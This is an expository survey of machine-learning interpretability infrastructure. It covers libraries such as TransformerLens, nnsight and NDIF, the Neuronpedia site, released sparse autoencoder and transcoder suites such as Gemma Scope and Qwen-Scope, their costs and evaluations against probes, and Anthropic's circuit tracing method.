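Some models don't fit TransformerLens's assumptions. A reward model, which developers use in training to grade another model's answers, produces a score instead of a next word. *reward-lens* (2026) points out that TransformerLens's high-level functions rely on the vocabulary matrix $W_U$, which reward models don't use, so the *reward-lens* developers built a separate library on Hugging Face's code. The new library also stores a component's measured contribution and the effect of patching it as different types of result, which makes it harder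 to report a correlation as a cause.

SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens had its own code for using them but dropped it in version 2 in favour of SAELens. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features that SAELens now includes. Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so they need artificial ones to check how many an autoencoder recovers.

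MURANO, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, combines several of these libraries. Researchers list the steps of an experiment, such as loading, recording, patching and scoring, and each step has defined inputs and outputs. The head-by-head patching of GPT-2 small took 17 statements in MURANO and 35 in nnsight alone, though Makou and colleagues caution that such counts don't measure ease of use. They also compared the documentation of several libraries and found that only MURANO directly offered all seven operations they considered. They chose the seven themselves, and users can fill most gaps in the other libraries with extra code or a companion package.

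| Library | How it reaches the model | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | Converts the weights to its own implementation | Same names in every model | Slow to add architectures; numbers can differ from the original |
| TransformerLens 3 | Wraps the original through an adapter | Same names, original numbers | One adapter per architecture |
| nnsight | Wraps the original | Works on any PyTorch network; can run remotely | Names differ between models |
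| pyvene | Wraps the original | Shareable and trainable interventions | Complex interventions run less efficiently |
| SAELens | Works alongside another library | Trains and loads sparse autoencoders | Most other operations need extra code |
| MURANO | Uses nnterp and nnsight | One script for a whole experiment | Inherits the limits of both |
| interp-engine | Adds access points to vLLM | Speed on large models | New, with a short track record |

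### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets anyone examine the internals of open models without installing software or owning a GPU. Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. It soon included a game in which players explained what a neuron responds to. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. He closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

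Most of the site's content is now features from sparse autoencoders, and each feature has its own page. The page shows the passages of text that activate the feature most strongly, the tokens it makes more likely, and how often it is active. It usually also has a short explanation of the feature, often written by a language model that has read the passages. Visitors can type in a sentence to see whether the feature responds to it, which is a quick way to catch a wrong explanation. Each page's link is permanent, so a paper can link to the exact feature it discusses.

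Users can search for features whose explanations are close in meaning to a phrase. They can also enter a text, and the site runs it through the model and lists the features that respond most. The second method can find relevant features even when their explanations are poor.

Users can find out what a feature does by *steering* the model with it, which means adding the feature's vector to the model's activations while it generates text. If the steering is too strong, the text breaks down. In MURANO, Makou and colleagues steered a small Gemma 2 model with a feature for California on four unrelated prompts. At a strength of 420, two of the outputs contained broken or repeated bits of words, and at 2,000 all four became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Neuronpedia lets users set the strength, so they can look for a level at which the text still makes sense.

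Programmers can use all of these functions from their own code through an interface that Neuronpedia has offered since March 2024. The site has over 50 million searchable features and other vectors, and more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. It lists 43 models, all with open weights. In June 2026, Neuronpedia announced a browser for over 36,000 attention heads on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Companies also publish research tools on the site, including Anthropic's circuit tracer, natural language autoencoders and Jacobian lens.

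Lin released the site's code and data on March 31, 2025, when the site covered 11 models and took up about four terabytes. Until then, his small team had to build every addition itself and spend time on each collaboration with researchers. The team paused most new features for two months to prepare the release. Researchers can now add to the code or run a private copy of the site with their own model and data. According to the donation page *Decode*, the code and data carry the MIT licence, so others could legally take over if the team stopped. But they would need money for servers, because steering and live tests require running the models.

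Many outsiders try Anthropic's methods through Neuronpedia, a site that Anthropic helps fund. Its other supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF and Manifund.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Neuronpedia offers a fixed set of experiments. Researchers who want to write new ones for a very large model need direct access to many GPUs, which the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides remotely. Northeastern University runs the project with the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to launch NDIF, as Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* reports.

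Researchers write an experiment in nnsight, try it on a small model on their own computer, and add `remote=True` to run it on NDIF. Before running the commands, the software turns them into an *intervention graph*, a list of operations with the points where each one reads from or writes to the model. It sends this graph to NDIF, where a copy of the model is already in memory. The servers run the model with the extra operations in place and send back only the values the researcher asked to save. A model such as Llama 3.1 405B is spread over many GPUs. Each GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the weights, so the researcher doesn't have to write code for the split.

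The intervention graph lets many people share one copy of a model. NDIF applies each experiment without permanently changing the shared model, so one user's edits don't affect another's results. Users of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, each need a separate copy because they can run arbitrary code inside the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two took about equally long to run a model without changes. NDIF was much faster for activation patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back. NDIF also took less time than loading a model on one's own similar machine when the model had 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, the communication delay outweighed the time saved.

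According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. Others can run the nnsight and NDIF software on their own hardware. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a browser version. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* reports that more than 100 universities and labs use the service.

The largest model on that page is Llama 3.1 405B. Most university groups could not run it themselves, but it dates from 2024. NDIF can load other models on request, though one the size of Kimi K3 would occupy most of a small cluster.

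### How fragile the shared tools are

Very few people maintain this software. After Nanda stopped working on TransformerLens, Bryce Meyer took over. In 2025, Meyer asked for $10,000 on the grant site Manifund to spend two months on the new version, plus $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda funded the two months. A supporter noted on Manifund that over 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta and the safety organizations Apollo Research and METR. Meyer later found money to work full-time until the end of the year, but then had to step back. The project continued because he knew Jonah Larson, a software engineer, from an earlier job. Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3 two months later.

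AI coding tools have made such work cheaper. Larson is developing a tool that has Claude draft new adapters, and Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance. Lin and colleagues say that building a new interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt. Researchers still have to check carefully that each tool gives correct numbers, so more tools mean more checking.

NDIF has far more money than TransformerLens but depends heavily on a single government agency, the NSF. According to HigherGov, a site that tracks US government spending, the NSF's commitments to NDIF rose from an initial $1.6 million to $6.2 million, short of the $9 million it announced. If NDIF ran out of money, its software would remain available, but many of its users would have nowhere to run the largest models.

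Errors in shared code can affect many studies at once. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, layers in Qwen and Llama models returned a tuple whose first item was the activations. Version 4.54 made them return the activations directly, so existing code that asked for the first item could get the activations for only the first text in a batch. The programs often kept running, and Dumas writes that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Automatic checks in nnterp caught the problem on the first day. Researchers who use MURANO depend on nnterp, nnsight and Transformers, so a change in any of them can affect their results.

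According to its release notes, which Safety CLI republishes, TransformerLens 2.2.0 greatly improved model accuracy "across the board", and its developers urged everyone to update. Some earlier results must therefore have come from less accurate versions of the models, though nobody seems to have worked out which conclusions this affected, if any. Lin compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools, which he helped fix.

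Repeating a study with the same library won't reveal errors of this kind. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues on what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google", and Ortu and colleagues found that a few attention heads largely determine which it does.

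Dotsinski and colleagues started from the original code, which was spread over several branches and needed many repairs. They also found a mistake in the data. Ortu and colleagues had written that the models gave the correct fact for every prompt when the "Redefine" sentence was absent. GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, and Pythia 6.9B for 9,137. After correcting the data, Dotsinski and colleagues still confirmed the main findings on both models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialized. One head strongly favoured the copied word, while support for the fact was spread over several.

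This valuable check was possible because the models, data and code were all public, and the final experiments took only 57 hours on one GPU. But both teams loaded their models through TransformerLens, so an error in the library could have affected both sets of results. The rerun of the Mary and John experiment in MURANO is stronger evidence in this respect, because it used nnsight and the original Hugging Face model. It also links the two lines of work, because the heads in GPT-2 small that work against the right name, 10.7 and 11.10, are the same two that Ortu and colleagues identified as determining the choice between "Apple" and "Google".

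Shared tools also affect which models people study. Before version 3 of TransformerLens, anyone who wanted to study a model it didn't support had to adapt the library, use another library or choose a different model. Larson hopes version 3 will close the gap between the models the library supports and those people want to study. It probably has for basic access to activations in most text models.

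Neuronpedia's selection is much narrower. Of its 43 models, 21 are Gemma models from Google and 12 are Qwen models from Alibaba. It has three Llama models and two OLMo models, but nothing from Mistral or Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. The selection partly reflects which models researchers already wanted to study. But a student who picks a Gemma model can start from millions of features with explanations, while one who picks Kimi K3 would first have to train a sparse autoencoder on a model too large for nearly all universities to run.

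## Released sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because individual neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a language model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. A common hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that only a few of these directions are active on any one token. Researchers use SAEs to find these directions without listing the concepts in advance. Training one SAE is fairly cheap, but training a set that covers a whole model is so expensive that most outside researchers depend on the suites that companies and a few volunteers have released.

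### How a sparse autoencoder works

Take the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at one token, a vector $x$ of 2,304 numbers. In the design that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe, an encoder first computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, which might have 16,384 of them:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}.$$

A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest. JumpReLU, the rule in Gemma Scope, has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature:

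$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three features have scores of 3.1, 0.9 and 0.2. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the first, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 for each feature keeps the first two. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token under JumpReLU, whereas TopK keeps the same number for every token, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

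Finally, a decoder rebuilds the activation from the features that are left:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the residual stream. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active columns, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant. When people steer a model with a feature on Neuronpedia, that feature's column is the vector they add.

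Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A TopK SAE doesn't need the second term because $k$ sets the number of active features. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature matches a human concept, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

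The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.226 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 38 active features per token, at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. A version with about 76 active features had an FVU of 0.186, which still left almost a fifth of the variance unexplained.

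A reconstruction with a small FVU can still make the model's predictions much worse, so Lieberum and colleagues also put the reconstruction back into the running model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Replacing the residual stream hurt predictions more than replacing the output of an attention or MLP sublayer, although the FVU was about the same. They suggest this is because one sublayer contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

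An SAE describes an activation at one point but doesn't show how the model computed it. *Transcoders* are meant to fill this gap. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. If $x$ is now that input and $y(x)$ the true output, the error to minimize is

$$\lVert y(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

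The optional last term handles any linear part of the MLP's computation, so the sparse features only have to account for the rest. With the attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is linear, so researchers can calculate it without running a separate experiment for each pair. Anthropic's circuit tracing uses a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

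### What a full suite costs

For the SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the encoder and decoder matrices each have 16,384 × 2,304 entries. Together that makes about 75 million weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. But this SAE covers only one site in one layer. The model has 26 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. That comes to

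$$75.5 \text{ million} \times 26 \times 3 \approx 5.9 \text{ billion}$$

weights, or slightly fewer in practice because the attention vectors are shorter. The suite for a model with 2.6 billion parameters is already more than twice as large as the model, and this is only the narrowest dictionary. They also trained SAEs with 65,536 features at every site, which adds about 23 billion weights. Then they repeated each SAE at several levels of sparsity, since different studies need different levels.

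Training time adds up in the same way. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips take 45 milliseconds to process one batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 features. An SAE of this width trains on 8 billion tokens, so training takes about a day. They trained SAEs of this width at 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B, which would take the same eight chips about four months at a single level of sparsity.

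Storage is a problem too. Saving the activations once takes much less compute than running the model again for every SAE, but 8 billion tokens' worth from one site of Gemma 2 9B fills about 100 tebibytes. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes and used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a fifth of that would occupy one A100 for around 13 years at half its peak speed. Gemma Scope 2 stored about 110 petabytes and trained over a trillion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

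Useful SAEs can also be trained with less compute. In *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, used their leftover computing allowance to train SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained on 750 million tokens, less than a fifth of the smallest amount in Gemma Scope, and did little tuning. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, their SAE left about 20% of the variance unexplained with 40 active features. That is close to the Gemma Scope figure above, though the two measurements used different texts and the MATS dictionary is twice as wide. They used less compute mainly because they covered fewer sites, widths and levels of sparsity. Their release lacks the attention and MLP SAEs that someone would need to follow a computation through those layers.

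### The released suites

Gemma Scope, released in 2024, set the pattern for later releases. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, and the full set, which includes every sparsity level, has more than 2,000 SAEs. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B but only three layers of the 27B model. Before it, SAE studies of more modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the best-known studies were of closed models, so outsiders couldn't build on them.

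Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It adds transcoders at every layer and dictionaries of up to a million features at four layers of each model. Cross-layer transcoders are available for only the two smallest models because they take so much compute to train. Every SAE and transcoder also comes in a version for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues made these versions by further training the base model's SAEs on the chat model's replies to real users' prompts.

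Llama 3.1 8B is the best-covered of Meta's models. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has 256 SAEs and transcoders for it, with dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the OpenMOSS team trained on SlimPajama, a public text dataset, while Google used proprietary data for both of its suites. Outsiders can therefore download Gemma Scope but can't retrain it exactly as Google did.

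Alibaba's Qwen team released its own suite, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in May 2026. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, for a total of 544 SAEs by the layer counts it gives. All of them are on the residual stream and use a TopK of 50 or 100. The team presents the suite as tools for developers. In one of its examples, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how active they were, found one for Chinese text near the top and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. The team chose this single example, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

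The Qwen suite also has gaps. All but one of its seven models are base models, and the training data is in-house. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents an alternative suite for Qwen3's instruction-tuned models. Its SAEs were trained on the public FineWeb-Edu data and also cover attention and MLP outputs.

The start-up Goodfire chose a larger model over full coverage. Its *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, with 121 active features on average. Goodfire removed "toxic features" before releasing it and asks safety researchers who want those features to get in touch. Safety researchers are probably the most likely to need them, so they have to ask permission for part of the work the release was meant to support.

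Volunteers have trained SAEs for many newer models. Neuronpedia hosts David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Bartosz Cywinski's for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and Andy Arditi's for gpt-oss-20b. Chanin's Qwen 3.5 SAEs date from May 2026 and the Gemma 4 ones from June, according to the site's pages for *Qwen3.5-0.8B* and *Gemma-4-E2B*. Visitors can browse the features of all these SAEs, but for some, including the one for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model in Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, they can't run their own sentences through the model. If these few people lost interest or access to computing power, some of the models would have no SAEs at all.

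Licences differ more among SAEs than coverage alone would suggest, as these releases show.

| Release | Models | Coverage | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, partly 27B | All layers and three sites for 2B and 9B | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | All layers, three sites, plus transcoders | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All layers, residual stream only | Qwen's own licence |
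| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | One layer | Llama 3.3 licence |
| Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs | Several Gemma 4 base models | Selected layers, residual stream | None declared |

CC-BY-4.0 lets anyone reuse and change the SAEs if they credit the makers. Qwen's model card refers to custom terms. Without a declared licence, it is unclear whether others may publish modified copies, although at least one person has done so.

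### What researchers have done with them

Google DeepMind lists hallucination among the problems that the first Gemma Scope helped people study. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about sports players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Among Gemma Scope's features, they found some that were active only on known names or only on unknown ones, across all four categories. When they steered the chat model with an "unknown" feature, it declined to answer questions about names it knew, and when they used a "known" feature, it made up answers about names it didn't know.

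The researchers found this distinction without training a classifier, and their interventions showed that the features affect the chat model's answers. Two of the four authors had also worked on Gemma Scope, so the study wasn't entirely independent, but anyone could have done it with the published files.

In that study, features from a base model also worked in the chat model, but this isn't true of every model. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it* (2026), Andrew Tawfeek tested three of Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs, made for the base model, on the chat version. On about 262,000 tokens of ordinary text, the variance explained (1 minus the FVU) was −1008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. A negative value means the SAE does worse than guessing the average, so these SAEs were useless on the chat model.

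Tawfeek then continued their training on the chat model's activations with about 25 million tokens per layer, a fortieth as many as the original training used. The variance explained rose to between 0.81 and 0.87, still with about 100 active features. The dictionaries were evidently a good starting point. But he ran the training only once per layer and didn't check how the reconstructions affect the model's predictions.

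He also found a problem with how people evaluate SAEs. On the base model, an earlier check with seven short texts had put the variance explained at 0.87 to 0.89, but on long passages it was only 0.19 at layer 7. One token in a thousand accounted for 88% of the squared error there, and without those tokens the figure rose to 0.90. The short texts had not revealed these large errors, and a plain average over the long passages made the SAE look much worse than it was on nearly every token.

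*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines a related problem on a larger scale. A few activation values in a language model can be far larger than the rest. They make up much of the variance, so an SAE can get a low FVU by reproducing them well and still do poorly on the other values. The paper compares the total FVU of 44 released SAEs with a "content" FVU meant to correct for this. The SAEs come from both Gemma Scope suites, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. For the two Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 6 mentioned above, the content FVU was about 6% higher than the total, so the correction made little difference there.

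The same study tested six SAEs from Qwen-Scope, whose developers had filtered out activations with extremely large overall size during training. They didn't publish the threshold, so others can't apply exactly the same filter. Such filters may also miss some outliers. The activations for Tawfeek's troublesome tokens were not unusually large, and removing the largest 0.1% of activations made no difference to his results.

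### Do the features beat simpler methods?

All of these tests measure how well an SAE reproduces activations, but most people want to use its features for other tasks. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared a linear probe on the raw activations with probes that could use only a few SAE features, and tested both on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. The probe on raw activations was nearly perfect. The SAE probes fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then cut back its basic research on SAEs.

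SAEs compare even less favourably with linear probes when size is considered. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream needs some labelled examples but has only 2,304 weights, while the smallest SAE for the same activations has about 75 million.

SAEs also did poorly at steering in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Stanford group behind pyvene. It tested how well various methods could detect a concept in a text and how well they could get Gemma 2 2B and 9B to write about it. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, which should have helped the SAEs, but they did poorly at detection too. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other steering method. For detection, the best results came from subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

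AxBench may have understated how well SAEs can steer models, because a feature's label usually describes the texts that activate the feature, not its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues (2025) showed that many features detect a concept but hardly affect what the model writes, so a feature with a convincing label can be the wrong one to steer with. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering scores were two to three times higher and came close to those of methods that learn from labelled examples.

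In the DeepMind and AxBench tests, researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods for such cases, and consider SAEs better suited to finding out which features exist. In the hallucination study, for example, nobody had to know beforehand that the model has features for names it doesn't recognize. SAEs are harder to evaluate on this kind of task because there is no list of right answers to check the results against.

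The usual scores, sparsity and reconstruction error, don't help much with choosing between SAEs either. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures in SAEBench. As Barez and colleagues note, a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction error didn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. *Matryoshka* SAEs did slightly worse on the usual scores but much better at separating concepts. In these SAEs, the first features in the dictionary have to give a usable reconstruction without the rest. The MATS participants required this of the first 128 features, then of the first 512, and so on.

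Matryoshka training is supposed to prevent *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a feature for that word does. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss such cases without noticing. Google used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2.

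### Can a sparse copy stand in for the model?

Training an SAE twice on the same data gives different dictionaries, which shouldn't happen if SAEs found a model's true features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random starting point changes. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features were shared between training runs of one large SAE on Llama 3 8B. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary more. This is unfortunate for safety research, since a feature for deception, for example, might well be rare.

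Researchers can train several SAEs and keep the features they share, but this multiplies the already large amount of compute required. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra random seeds for one setting at the layers it covers in most detail, so outsiders can at least test how stable its features are there.

A deeper difficulty is that researchers who use SAEs or transcoders often analyze the sparse copy instead of the model. Barez and colleagues call this the *proxy fidelity problem*. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the copy, the model might still have one in the part that the copy fails to reconstruct, or it might compute the same result differently.

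This problem probably affects transcoders more than SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation that the model computed, so the main doubt is whether later layers use the same features. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation. Its features can predict the MLP's output accurately on ordinary text but still respond differently from the MLP when a researcher changes the input.

McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their SAEs further so that the model's predictions would stay close to the original when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. This makes the sparse copy a better substitute in practice, but matching outputs don't show that the computation is the same. To test that, Barez and colleagues suggest making the same change to a variable in the copy and to its supposed counterpart in the model, then checking whether both respond the same way. Outsiders can run this test on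 an open-weight model, but a published SAE for a closed model wouldn't be enough because they would also need the model itself.

### Did free suites keep a weak method popular?

The free suites may have drawn more attention to SAEs than the method deserves. Probes take little compute, so researchers could always train them without Google's help, but SAEs were too expensive for most universities until companies paid for the training. Once the features were freely available, with labels and a website, a student could start an SAE project in an afternoon. Some of the method's popularity must come from this convenience, though no one seems to have measured how much.

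AxBench used Gemma Scope, and any outsider who doubted the companies' claims about SAEs could do the same. Without public suites, those claims would have rested mostly on examples that the companies selected from their own models. Critics would have had to train large SAEs themselves, and the companies could have blamed any bad result on poor training.

Google DeepMind has lowered its expectations for SAEs but not given up on them, and it released its largest suite nine months after publishing its negative results. In the paper for that suite, McDougall and colleagues are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" but still interested in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour. They also list comparisons with simple baselines among the problems they would like others to work on. Circuit tracing and debugging seem reasonable uses of the suites, provided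 researchers run those baselines, because a paper that reports an interesting SAE feature without trying a probe or a prompt leaves open whether the SAE was needed.

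## How methods built on closed models reach outside researchers

Anthropic developed circuit tracing, one of the uses of transcoders that still interests Google DeepMind's team, on models that outsiders can't download. It has since developed natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens on its Claude models. For each method, Anthropic published a paper whose main results concern closed models and released tools for applying the method to open ones. Outsiders can use all three methods, but they can't repeat most of the experiments in the papers.

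### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out to follow a model's computation step by step from the prompt to the next word. They first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all of the model's MLPs. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for its features at layer $\ell'$, it predicts the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

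$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Models often amplify the same piece of information across many layers. Ordinary per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for it at each of those layers, while a cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature, which makes the resulting diagrams much simpler.

A transcoder's imitation of a model's MLPs is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with the predictions of a 10-million-feature transcoder, their largest for that model. On test prompts that excluded the easiest cases, the most likely next token stayed the same only half the time.

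They therefore build a corrected copy of the model for one prompt at a time. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position, and they hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the real run. On that prompt, the copy gives exactly the same output as the model, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. If $a_s$ is the activation of a source feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths from it to a later feature $t$, the effect is

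$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the errors the researchers added back, and the likely output tokens. The effects on a feature add up to its score before the sparsity threshold is applied.

One example in the paper is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the attention heads attend, which the method takes as given. An attribution graph can therefore show what information moved between two positions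 but not why it moved.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. An automatic pruning step removes about 90% of the nodes but keeps about 80% of the influence on the output. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections usually remain. Researchers group the nodes by hand, which leaves room for wishful interpretation.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original model. They switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between the effects in the graph and the measured effects was 0.72. In a broader test, they perturbed the model and the corrected copy in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8), but they diverged over the following layers. A graph is therefore best treated as a set of hypotheses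 to test with interventions, which require access to the model.

In March 2025, outsiders had no such model. Anthropic had applied the method to the 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which it trained transcoders with up to 30 million features. It published a detailed description, code for the pruning step, a simplified version of its viewer under the MIT licence, and many finished graphs. Readers could click through these graphs, but they couldn't make graphs for their own prompts or switch off a feature to test Anthropic's interpretation.

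The paper also estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B, both open models. Many university groups could manage the first, but few could manage the second, especially if they needed several attempts.

Nine weeks after the paper, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library that produces attribution graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme, and the Neuronpedia version to Decode Research. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and for Gemma it relied on transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope project. An outside researcher who traced a circuit in Gemma that summer was using Anthropic's method on Google's model and transcoders, probably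 on Neuronpedia's servers. If Google had kept its transcoders private, someone would have had to train new ones first.

These early graphs also differed from the ones in the paper because the library didn't yet support cross-layer transcoders. Version 0.2 added that support in August 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research were working on the method together. Four teams split the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. The collaboration released cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and EleutherAI published training code for people with few GPUs. The Anthropic fellows supplied ordinary transcoders for Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model.

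Outsiders could now also test their interpretations. In Lin's example, the model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggests that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas, then to the state's capital. When Lin suppressed the features for "capital", the answer changed to "Texas". When he suppressed the features for "Texas", it changed to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a feature for California produced "Sacramento". All three results fit the two-step explanation.

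The released tools covered only small models and short texts. At that time, Neuronpedia limited Qwen3 4B prompts to 64 tokens, too few to trace most of what a reasoning model writes before it answers. Anthropic did not release its transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) explains a model's activations in ordinary text, whereas someone reading an attribution graph has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An outside researcher arrived at a closely related design at about the same time.

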